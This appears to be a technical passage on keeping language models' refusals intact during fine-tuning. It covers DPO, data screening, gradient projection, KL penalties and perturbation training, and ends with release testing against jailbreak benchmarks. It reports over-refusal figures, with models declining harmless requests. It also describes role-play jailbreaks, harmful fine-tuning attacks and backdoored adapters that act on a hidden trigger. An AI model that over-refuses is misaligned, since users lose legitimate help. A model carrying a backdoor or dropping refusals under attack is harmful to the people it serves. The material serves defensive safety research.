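The safety data come mainly from WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. The first two contain direct and disguised harmful requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them. CoCoNot adds other requests a model should not simply fulfil, such as incomplete questions or questions that treat the model as human. Lambert and colleagues found that CoCoNot's contrasting harmless prompts helped prevent over-refusal.

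To see what the safety data contributed, they repeated the SFT stage for the 8B model without it. The average on their safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. Including safety data at this stage therefore seems to do little harm to other skills. The score of 74.7 also suggests that the model learned much of its safety behaviour from the rest of the data.

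At the DPO stage, the two projects chose the better answer in different ways. For Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harm. For Olmo 3, the chosen answer in many pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, with no rating needed. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the development team, the model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the quality of the chosen one. Ettinger and colleagues' results support this. Further SFT on the large model's answers cut a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. On a harmful prompt, however, such a pair teaches refusal only if the larger model happened to refuse and the smaller one did not.

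The pipeline has to pin the whole data mix, because changing one part can affect skills that seem unrelated to it. In Ettinger and colleagues' DPO experiments, adding more coding prompts lowered a coding score from 68.5 to 51.7, and removing the safety prompts lowered it to 51.0.

After each stage, both teams ran a benchmark suite that included safety tests. Scores in the table below are best compared within a row, and higher is safer.

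| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

All five general-purpose models ended with a lower safety score than after SFT. The two Think models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, started much lower and improved. Because Ai2 published the checkpoint from every stage, outsiders can trace these changes to particular data.

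The averages don't show where the losses occurred. Between SFT and the final Tülu 3 8B, the score on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which use role-play to get a model to break its rules, fell from 88.3 to 62.0. The score on HarmBench, where most requests are direct, fell only from 98.4 to 94.7. The score on XSTest, which also gives credit for answering harmless questions that look suspicious, rose from 90.4 to 93.3.

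Neither team made safety a separate condition for moving to the next stage. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint by its scores on maths and instruction-following. Ettinger and colleagues ranked Instruct checkpoints by average score, then looked at answer length and tried each model by hand. Lambert and colleagues kept some benchmarks unseen until the end to check for overfitting, but none of these tested safety. Two of their six safety tests come from the same collections as the training data, so the scores may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar attacks.

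Lineage can also branch. The SFT version of Olmo 3 Think 32B is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates, so its record needs to list both as parents. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the SFT version of Think and inherited whatever that model had learned from its 2.27 million examples.

### The DPO loss

Each DPO example consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Training minimizes this loss:

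```
loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)  −  log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] )
```

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the frozen copy made at the start of the stage. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

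Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen answer is a 10-token refusal, and the rejected answer is 20 tokens of harmful help.

| | Refusal (chosen) | Harmful help (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| log π_ref | −12 | −18 |
| log π, after some training | −10 | −21 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |

With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training both changes were zero, so the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693.

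Both Ai2 recipes set β = 5 and divide each change by the length of its answer, which counters a tendency to favour long answers. The number inside σ becomes 5 × (2/10) − 5 × (−3/20) = 1.75, and the loss is 0.160.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the refusal had become less likely, with a change of −1, and the harmful answer had changed by −6, the first formula would still give 0.474. A falling DPO loss therefore does not prove that the model refuses more often, so the team has to generate answers and check them.

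The settings at this stage need to be recorded because they can change the results. In one set of trials by Lambert and colleagues, lowering β from 5 to 2 cut the average benchmark score from 53.4 to 46.8, while training for one epoch instead of three raised it to 57.3. To save memory, they also calculated the π_ref values once and stored them. A team that does this should keep the frozen model's hash with the stored values so that a later run doesn't use them with a different model.

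### Screening the data

Fine-tuned models can reveal personal details from their training data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning made it easier to recover details such as a named person's date of birth or city, and that the effect generally grew with model size. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied personal data that appeared only in the inputs, not in the answers the model was learning to write, and compared four remedies. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the model, sometimes reduced leaks the most, but it was unstable and could make the model less useful. DPO balanced privacy and usefulness more consistently, but none of the remedies eliminated leaks.

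Removing personal details before training is safer, though filters miss some. On a public benchmark, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that marks personal data in text, found about 98% of the labelled items (OpenAI, 2026). At that rate, if 20,000 messages contained one detail each, it would miss about 400. The filter found 96.5% of passwords and access keys, but about a quarter of what it flagged did not match the benchmark's labels, partly because of disagreements about where a secret starts and ends. Performance also depends on the kind of text, and fine-tuning the filter on a small sample from another dataset improved it greatly. The insurer should therefore label some of its own messages and measure what the filter misses.

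In the booking-support experiments in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, refusals fell furthest when the training messages contained personal data. In those runs, at least 10% of responses were harmful and also leaked personal data. Some models gave out sensitive identifiers even in reply to philosophical questions. Swapping the speakers' roles in the training messages reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

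Removing personal data is not enough to preserve refusals, because the models trained without it also became less safe. It is unclear why personal data made things worse, because removing names and numbers also changes the wording and format of the messages, which can affect refusals.

Ettinger and colleagues used existing safety tags to remove unsafe material from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The filtering step that included this check removed 14.6% of one batch and 48.1% of another. A filter that checks only the request can also delete good refusals. To keep those refusals, teams need to screen answers separately from prompts, or add refusal examples back from a dedicated safety set as Ai2 did.

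**Test-set overlap.** If test prompts are in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. Lambert and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens shared by a training prompt and a test prompt, and counted the test prompt as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of its tokens. Removing matches with the safety tests eliminated 5.4% of their WildChat data, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak. This method misses paraphrases. They also tried comparing prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

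Each of these filters checks for a known kind of problem, usually one example at a time. Data that passes them can still produce a misaligned model, so the team has to test the model as well as the data.

### Recording why one answer was preferred

A dataset's hash identifies its preference labels but doesn't show why each one was chosen. If an AI judge returned only "answer A is better", nobody can later tell whether it misread the request. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tested a way to record the judge's intermediate decisions.

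Lyu and Rahmani had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assign a topic to each prompt and answer nine yes-or-no questions about the prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn the topic and answers into one of five verdicts, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict is labeled as chosen. Anyone with the rules and the stored topics and answers can recompute the label without running the model again. They also used a logic solver to show that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case.

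After DPO training on 465 labelled pairs, with five seeds, refusals of harmless prompts that look unsafe fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, while refusals of toxic prompts fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. The model over-refused less but didn't get better at refusing harmful requests. In a test of 200 prompts, the labelling model gave unusable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A pipeline that silently dropped such failures would lose examples about self-harm, one of the areas where they are most needed.

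A reproducible label can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks how to dispose of old cleaning chemicals safely, and the labelling model gives the prompt the topic "chemistry and biology" and marks it as a request for a method. Under the rules, a useful answer then counts as harmful compliance and a refusal as justified, so training would teach the fine-tuned model to over-refuse. An auditor could use the record to find the rule responsible and correct every label that depended on it, although the record would not prevent the mistake.

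### Checkpoints and adapters from other people

A team that starts from someone else's fine-tune inherits training it may know nothing about. Whoever trained it could have used personal data, removed refusals or planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. An adapter carries the same risks despite its small size. If its maker merges it into the full weights before publishing them, the result looks like any other checkpoint. Some older file formats can also run hidden code when a program loads them, so teams should use formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors.

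Traits can also pass from one model to another through training data. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 partly on answers written by other companies' models, and had to filter out answers that named those models' developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. These traits were visible in the text, but other inherited traits may not be.

Datasets can also contain material from earlier datasets. Lambert and colleagues rejected ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, because the users who shared them had not agreed to their use in training. The researchers then had to remove ShareGPT material from a second dataset and reject a third whose prompts came from ShareGPT.

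A digital signature lets users detect tampering with a checkpoint. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that someone with the private key signed that exact file. The signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model or whether it is safe, so a backdoored model can have a valid signature.

A signed provenance record describes the parent model, data, code and settings used in a run. The signature shows who made the record, but not whether it is accurate. A record that the training system generates automatically is better evidence than one someone types afterwards, if the system is secure. Even an accurate record may identify a private dataset only by its hash. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a file is the right one, but can't learn from it what the dataset contains.

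If an adapter's training is undocumented, the insurer can often avoid the problem by training its own adapter on the original developer's release. If it needs the undocumented adapter, it should pin both the adapter and the exact parent model, then compare the adapted model with the parent alone. This test can find requests that the parent refuses but the adapted model answers, but it will probably miss a backdoor unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

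## Preserving safety behaviour during training

A team that controls the training run can try to preserve a model's refusals while it learns the task. Most methods need some extra material, usually a few hundred harmful requests with safe answers or a frozen copy of the starting model. Researchers designed many of these methods for companies that fine-tune models on data uploaded by customers, who might include harmful examples on purpose. The insurer's data are harmless, but training on them still reduces refusals. A method that works well against poisoned data may do little for the insurer, so the kind of data used in each experiment matters.

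### Mixing safety examples into the task data

The simplest method is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training set, which requires no change to the training code. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and used these sets to train LoRA adapters for two early LLaMA models and Falcon 7B. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 2% to 5% of the training set (usually summarised as 3%), was enough to make the models' answers much less harmful without lowering scores on standard benchmarks.

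Adding more safety examples caused over-refusal. With 2,000, the LLaMA model wrongly treated more than half of 50 harmless prompts as dangerous, including one asking where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that look harmful, and the Tülu 3 results with contrasting harmless prompts support this. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed harmful commands more often than models whose examples were phrased as commands, so a safety set should contain both.

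These experiments began with pretrained models that had no safety training, so they show how much safety behaviour a small set of examples can create, not how much it can preserve. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested preservation by fine-tuning three safety-trained models on questions about telecommunications. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a general set of harmful requests, for the largest and smallest fine-tuning datasets.

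| Model | Starting model | Large dataset, unprotected | Large dataset, with safety examples | Small dataset, unprotected | Small dataset, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 36.7 | 8.5 | 12.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 34.5 | 15.7 | 26.6 | 14.8 |

Safety examples removed most of the damage, and two of the three models ended up safer than they started. Task accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than in training without safety examples. For the large dataset of about 480,000 training examples, 2,500 safety examples (0.5%) were enough. The small dataset had 64 training examples, to which ten safety examples were added. Adding telecoms-specific refusals brought no notable further gain, which suggests that a team can start with a public safety set.

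Djuhera and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so some of the improvement may come from indiscriminate refusal. Safety examples made up about 14% of their medium-sized dataset, more than the 9% at which Bianchi and colleagues saw severe over-refusal.

Mixing in safety examples works less well when the task data contain harmful examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) added 100 safety examples to 1,000 task examples and varied how many of the 1,000 were harmful. The share of unsafe answers was 3.1% when 5% of the task examples were harmful and 37.5% when 25% were.

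### Removing the part of an update that opposes safety

Training lowers a loss by moving the weights against its gradient, which is the list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Yi and colleagues calculate two gradients at each step, g_task from the task data and g_safe from the safety data. If the two point in opposing directions, a step that improves the task makes safety worse. SafeGrad then subtracts the opposing part:

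```
if g_task · g_safe < 0:
    g_task' = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe
otherwise:
    g_task' = g_task

combined gradient = g_task' + ρ g_safe
```

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_task = (4, −7) and g_safe = (1, 2). Their dot product is 4 × 1 + (−7) × 2 = −10, which is negative, so the two gradients conflict. The squared length of g_safe is 1² + 2² = 5, so the correction subtracts −10/5 = −2 times g_safe from g_task, giving (4, −7) + 2 × (1, 2) = (6, −3). The dot product of this corrected task gradient with g_safe is 6 − 6 = 0, so a small step in the opposite direction to the corrected gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged. The constant ρ sets the weight of the safety data. With ρ = 1, adding g_safe to the corrected gradient gives (7, −1).

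The next table compares three possible updates with a learning rate of 0.01, using the approximation that holds for small steps.

| Gradient used | Value | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (4, −7) | −0.65 | +0.10 |
| Task plus safety, no projection | (5, −5) | −0.55 | +0.05 |
| Projected task plus safety | (7, −1) | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Simply adding the gradients still makes safety worse in this example because the task gradient is much larger. Projection reverses that, but the task improves more slowly.

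Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews, using data in which 10% of examples were harmful. Without protection, 51.0% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 16.7%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 3.9% while lowering task accuracy by about half a point. Gradient projection may not explain all of SafeGrad's advantage over mixing, because SafeGrad also gives safety data much more weight. It uses a batch of safety data at every step, whereas with mixing only one training example in eleven is a safety example.

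Projection should help the insurer less, because harmless data leave little conflict to remove. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. It was −0.16 when all the task data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and 0.02 when none were. The gradients may still conflict in individual batches, but on clean data SafeGrad is mostly ordinary training with an added safety term.

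### Holding the model near a frozen reference

The safety term can reward the model for writing specific refusals, or it can penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. The second approach runs a frozen copy of the starting model on the same safety prompts and compares the two models' probabilities for each next token. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

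```
KL = Σ p_ref(token) · log( p_ref(token) / p(token) )
```

The sum covers every possible next token. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the fine-tuned model gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. Suppose only two openings can follow a harmful request, "I can't" and "Sure", each treated as a single token.

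| Model | "I can't" | "Sure" | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After some fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| After more fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.15 |

The full loss is the task loss plus ρ times the average KL. At the first step, the model and the reference are identical, so the KL is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The penalty affects the updates only after the model has begun to differ from the reference.

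A KL term gives more information per example than a written refusal, because it compares the probabilities of all the tokens and not just the one in the example. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad left 4.6% of answers unsafe when it used KL and 31.5% when it trained on written refusals. The written refusals needed at least 100 examples to do about as well. The penalty also costs more. These are Yi and colleagues' results when 20% of the task data were harmful:

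| Method | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy | Memory × time (GB-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 54.1% | 94.4% | 7.3 |
| SafeGrad with written refusals | 11.7% | 93.7% | 14.4 |
| SafeGrad with KL | 4.4% | 93.5% | 27.7 |

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, including its failures. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) used one as a comparison method and got poor results. On harmless data, it left 54.4% of answers unsafe, compared with 48.6% for unprotected training, and reduced task accuracy from 94.2% to 85.8%. This may be partly because the reference model had little safety to preserve. Huang, Hu and Liu had safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, and even the version trained with their own method gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of harmful requests before any task training.

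Other penalties act on different parts of the model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. Huang and colleagues found that it reduced task accuracy to 88.6% without making the model safer on clean data. *AsFT* treats the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and one without safety training as a safe direction of change. Its premise is that changes at right angles to this direction make the model less safe. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) constrains only the scores of tokens typical of refusals.

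For mixture-of-experts models, a team can apply the penalty to the router. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that even harmless fine-tuning made the router send harmful requests to different experts, and that models became more harmful the more their routing changed.

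SafeMoE, a method from Kim and colleagues, uses 100 harmful instructions and a KL penalty to keep the model's routing close to the original during training. When OLMoE was trained on chat summaries mixed with harmful examples, SafeMoE cut its unsafe answers from 62% to 5%. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained on 500 purely harmful examples, SafeMoE cut unsafe answers from 84% to 7%. The penalty added about 2% to training time, partly because SafeMoE applies it once per epoch by default. Kim and colleagues did not report how well the method preserves refusals when the training data is entirely harmless.

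### Training against perturbations

Huang and colleagues tried to make safety behaviour more robust before a model is fine-tuned on a task. They observed that fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations of harmful requests, and reasoned that a model trained to refuse despite such changes would keep refusing after fine-tuning.

Their method, Vaccine, runs the model twice for each batch of safety data. The first run finds the small change to each layer's representation that would most increase the safety loss:

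```
ε_layer = ρ · g_layer / |g|
```

Here g_layer is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to that layer's representation, |g| is the length of the gradient across all layers, and ρ (separate from SafeGrad's ρ) limits the size of the change. The second run adds these changes and updates the weights so that the model gives the safe answer despite them. This doubles the time per step. The team then fine-tunes the model on its task as usual.

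After fine-tuning on harmless film reviews, the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 42.4% of harmful requests, a modest improvement on the 48.6% for a model with ordinary safety training. Its task accuracy was slightly lower, at 92.6% compared with 94.2%. A model with no safety training gave unsafe answers to only 34.2% of harmful requests after the same fine-tuning, so the score probably does not measure safety alone. A model trained to output one-word labels may seem safe because it no longer gives full answers.

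*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), combines perturbations with a frozen reference. Its method, SAFT, searches in several small steps for the perturbation that pushes the model's output furthest from the reference, as measured by KL, and trains the model to resist it. An optional second penalty, RepAnchor, limits changes in the layers that drift most. (An unrelated data-filtering method from 2024 is also called SAFT.)

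The developers measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. With both parts in use, attack success was 2.5% after training on code, 2.0% on finance and 4.0% on medicine, compared with 4.5% before fine-tuning. On a coding test, the protected model solved 78% of problems on its first attempt, up from 72% for the unprotected one.

### Choosing which examples to train on

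A team can also remove the examples most likely to harm safety, without changing the training method. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) does this with two reference sets: 50 trusted examples from the task and 5,000 harmful ones from a public collection. The frozen starting model turns every example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together. The method then weights the training examples to bring the dataset as a whole closer to the trusted set and further from the harmful one. It drops the 20% with the lowest weights and trains on the rest, emphasising those with higher weights.

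The experiments used 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. On a set of general instructions, the method reduced a judge model's harmfulness score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.426 to 0.197, and for Qwen3-8B from 0.649 to 0.166. The trusted examples had to come from the task itself. Replacing them with general safe examples raised the Llama score to 0.543, which was worse than using no protection.

In a control from the same experiments, dropping 20% of the examples at random lowered Llama's score by 0.066 on general instructions and raised it by 0.079 on school maths problems. Mixing in safety examples changed Llama's score by no more than 0.051 on any of the four main datasets, which is less than either change in the control, so those results can't show whether mixing helped.

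Selection can also work on parts of an answer. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* scores each answer for safety segment by segment and adjusts the training signal during the run, so training can keep the useful part of an answer that later turns harmful. The insurer's answers are all harmless, so both approaches have less to find. The push-pull method still beat ordinary training on clean data, but the score combined safety with helpfulness, so the size of the safety gain is unclear.

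### Why the evaluations conflict

Most of the results so far come from the people who developed the methods. Seth and colleagues tested a range of training-time defences through SafeTune, using the same data, training recipe and safety tests for each. They compared every protected run with an unprotected run of the same number of steps. Seven methods, including AsFT, barely beat unprotected training and failed to transfer across model families, leaving refusal rates at 22% or lower. An entry labelled "SafeGrad/Vaccine" did far better:

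| Model and training data | Starting model's refusal rate | Unprotected | SafeGrad/Vaccine entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 89.0% |

The protected Llama-3.1-8B also scored 10.1 points higher on a law test than the unprotected version. However, all three protected models refused more requests than their starting models. Some of the extra refusals may have been of harmless requests, but Seth and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for these models.

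*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports nearly the opposite result for Vaccine. After harmless medical training, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the unprotected model and 99% of the time against the one trained with Vaccine. After finance training, the rates were 81% and 94%. The other defences tested were inconsistent, as the next table shows.

| Method | Attack success, medical | Attack success, finance |
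|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Vaccine | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| SAP, which uses a learned detector of harmful content | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise, which disrupts representations of harmful content | 10.0% | 88.5% |

The most likely reason for the Vaccine result is that the experiments applied the method to different data than the original work did. Huang and colleagues perturb the model while it learns to refuse harmful requests, then train it on the task without perturbation. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* describes Vaccine as perturbing the model along the gradient of the task loss. In that form, the method trains the model to keep giving helpful task answers under perturbation, but not to refuse harmful requests. The paper's explanation is that, without harmful examples in the data, the perturbations push the model's representations towards harmful behaviour.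 That is plausible, but the attack success figures alone can't confirm it. Running both versions of Vaccine on the same model and data would be a direct test.

SafeTune's good result may not involve Vaccine. The score column in the table above is labelled only "SafeGrad", while the library's list of methods puts the two names together. SafeTune's sample code also passes the task data to Vaccine, as in the version that failed. The SafeTune result is therefore not reliable evidence that Vaccine works on harmless data.

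The difference between harmful and harmless data could explain several of the weaker results. SAP's detector was trained on harmful examples, and according to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* it never activates on harmless data, so the perturbations have no useful direction. SAP was also among the seven methods that barely helped in SafeTune, so its results are broadly consistent across the two evaluations.

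The task format also differs. Many of the developers' tests use film-review labels or news categories, while SafeTune and *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* train on material such as code and medical text. *Do as I Do (Safely)* argues that data with a single correct answer, such as multiple-choice questions, need separate study because they are structured differently from general instructions.

Settings and measurement add further uncertainty. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Vaccine, raising the perturbation size ρ from 0.01 to 10 reduced unsafe answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also reduced task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. SafeTune's single training recipe could make a method that needs a different learning rate look worse than it is. The seed effects that Fraser and colleagues found could explain small gaps between methods, but are unlikely to explain a jump from 14% to 99%.

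### Comparing methods on one's own model

Because results transfer poorly, a team has to test any method on its own model and data. Toolkits such as SafeTune and *SafeTuneBed* (2025) make this easier by running several defences with the same data and metrics. For comparison, the team also needs to train the same starting model with the same settings but without a defence.

The unprotected run should take as many steps as the protected one, because harmfulness can rise and fall during training. The insurer's second attempt took 846 steps, but without its 900 refusals the same three epochs would take only 804. The insurer can replace the refusals with 900 more claims examples, repeating some if necessary. It should also save checkpoints at the same steps in both runs and repeat the runs with several seeds.

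Each run then needs measurements of task accuracy, harmful compliance and over-refusal. These invented results show what the insurer could miss by leaving one out.

| Run | Claims accuracy | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71% | 3% | 6% |
| Unprotected, 846 steps | 88% | 9% | 4% |
| With 900 refusals | 87% | 2% | 19% |
| With 450 refusals and 450 answers to harmless lookalikes | 87% | 4% | 7% |

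The run with 900 refusals has the lowest rate of harmful compliance, but the resulting model also declines almost a fifth of harmless requests that look suspicious. These could include a customer asking what a policy pays after a suicide or an arson attack. The mixed set avoids most of these refusals, with harmful compliance two points higher.

The insurer should try mixing in safety examples first, because this adds little compute and has worked on harmless data with several safety-trained models. If harmful compliance is still too high, it should next try a KL penalty on safety prompts. SafeGrad with KL used almost four times the memory-time of unprotected training in Yi and colleagues' tests, and its projection step may add little on harmless data. The insurer should therefore test the penalty with and without projection before adopting both.

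## Testing a candidate model before release

A release test has to show whether the candidate still works, whether it now helps with requests it should decline, and whether it declines requests it should answer. Both the candidate and the starting model should run with the live service's chat template, system prompt and sampling settings. Fraser and colleagues found that even changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can shift a safety score substantially. They recommend repeating the fine-tuning, answer generation and scoring, because each adds variation.

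The table lists the tests in the order to run them. Coherence comes first because every later score is hard to interpret if the model no longer writes sensible answers.

| Test | Prompts | Score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and task accuracy | The insurer's held-out claims questions; IFEval, 541 instructions | Accuracy, perplexity | Fluent falsehoods on other subjects |
| Direct harmful requests | HarmBench, 400; SORRY-Bench, 440 | Refusal or harmful compliance rate | Disguised requests |
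| Adversarially worded requests | WildJailbreak, 500 from its adversarial part | Refusal rate | Attackers who adapt to the model's replies |
| Over-refusal | XSTest, 250 harmless prompts; OR-Bench-Hard, 1,320 | Refusal rate (lower is better) | Odd-sounding questions from real customers |
| Domain-specific harms | FinSafeEval, 142; LawSafeEval, 201 | Harmful compliance rate | Harms peculiar to insurance |
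| Multi-turn conversations | Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, 537 conversations | Share that end in harmful help | Users who react to this model's answers |
| Tool use | RedCode, 1,570 cases | Share of risky actions carried out | Tools that do not run code |
| Privacy leakage | Invented records that the insurer plants itself | Share of records recovered | Details that nobody thinks to ask for |

The conversation set dates from 2024, while evaluations published in 2026 used all the other public sets. Evaluations that name the same benchmark may use different prompts. For AdvBench, an older collection of harmful instructions, Seth and colleagues used 520 prompts, Han and Takahashi used 1,094, and Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues used only the first 100 (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, 2026). The insurer's lineage record therefore includes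 a hash of each prompt set.

### Coherence and task accuracy

The insurer scores the candidate on claims questions kept out of training, and on a general test to check whether its other skills have got worse. High refusal rates mean little without these scores. When Seth and colleagues compared ways of repairing fine-tuned models, one method, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero. A refusal test alone would not have revealed this.

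Perplexity is a rough measure of coherence. A separate language model reads each answer and estimates how predictable its tokens are:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token) )
```

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the scoring model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.83. Disjointed text scores higher than coherent text, but repetitive text can score very low, so the insurer should also track answer length and count duplicate answers.

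Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, showed in June 2026 why coherence has to be measured alongside safety. They gave 1,840 harmful prompts to every checkpoint from their runs with four models and five datasets. Of these prompts, 1,200 came from BeaverTails, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest.

Two of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word. On one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate Qwen checkpoints also appeared to be far more harmful than their starting models:

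| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 91.0% | 6.8% | 35.8% |

Llama Guard inflated these harm figures by labelling single-character answers unsafe when they were only incoherent. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled that unsafe too. It gave the same label to the starting model's answer, which contained actual cleaning tips.

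Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity on the answers to safety prompts every time. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the task. If the insurer's model only sorts claims into categories, it could be given a choice among several ways of hiding evidence, so that a single letter would be a meaningful answer. They cite work showing that models will pick harmful options in this format even when they refuse the open-ended version of the question.

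### Direct and disguised harmful requests

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist mostly of plainly worded requests for harmful help. Both are still in use. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), discussed below with judge models, drew on HarmBench, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) took 132 of its 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench to compare how 16 models refuse.

AILuminate, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is much larger. It has 12,000 public practice prompts per language, covering 12 categories of hazard, and another 12,000 private prompts for official tests. It grades each system against a reference system. A system is graded "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference, so a fine-tuned model could produce almost three times as many violations as its starting model and keep the same grade. The insurer needs the violation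 counts behind the grades to measure safety drift.

Testing a candidate model requires each benchmark's result separately, because an average can hide a low score. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench prompts but 22.1% of AdvBench prompts, and its average across seven sets was an unremarkable 56.5%. The average also gives each set equal weight, so a set of 200 prompts counts as much as a set of 1,290.

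Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Seth and colleagues used a trained classifier for HarmBench, but for AdvBench they checked whether the answer began with a standard refusal phrase. That check would miss a refusal such as "Stealing medicines puts patients at risk." Scoring both sets with the same judge would separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the scoring. For a clinical assistant that the same team built from Llama-3.2-3B, AdvBench gave the higher refusal rate, at 81.5% compared with 57.5% on HarmBench.

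Adversarial prompts disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction or role-play. MLCommons has a draft benchmark that applies such attacks to AILuminate prompts and measures how much worse a model does than on the plain versions. All 39 models MLCommons tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test.

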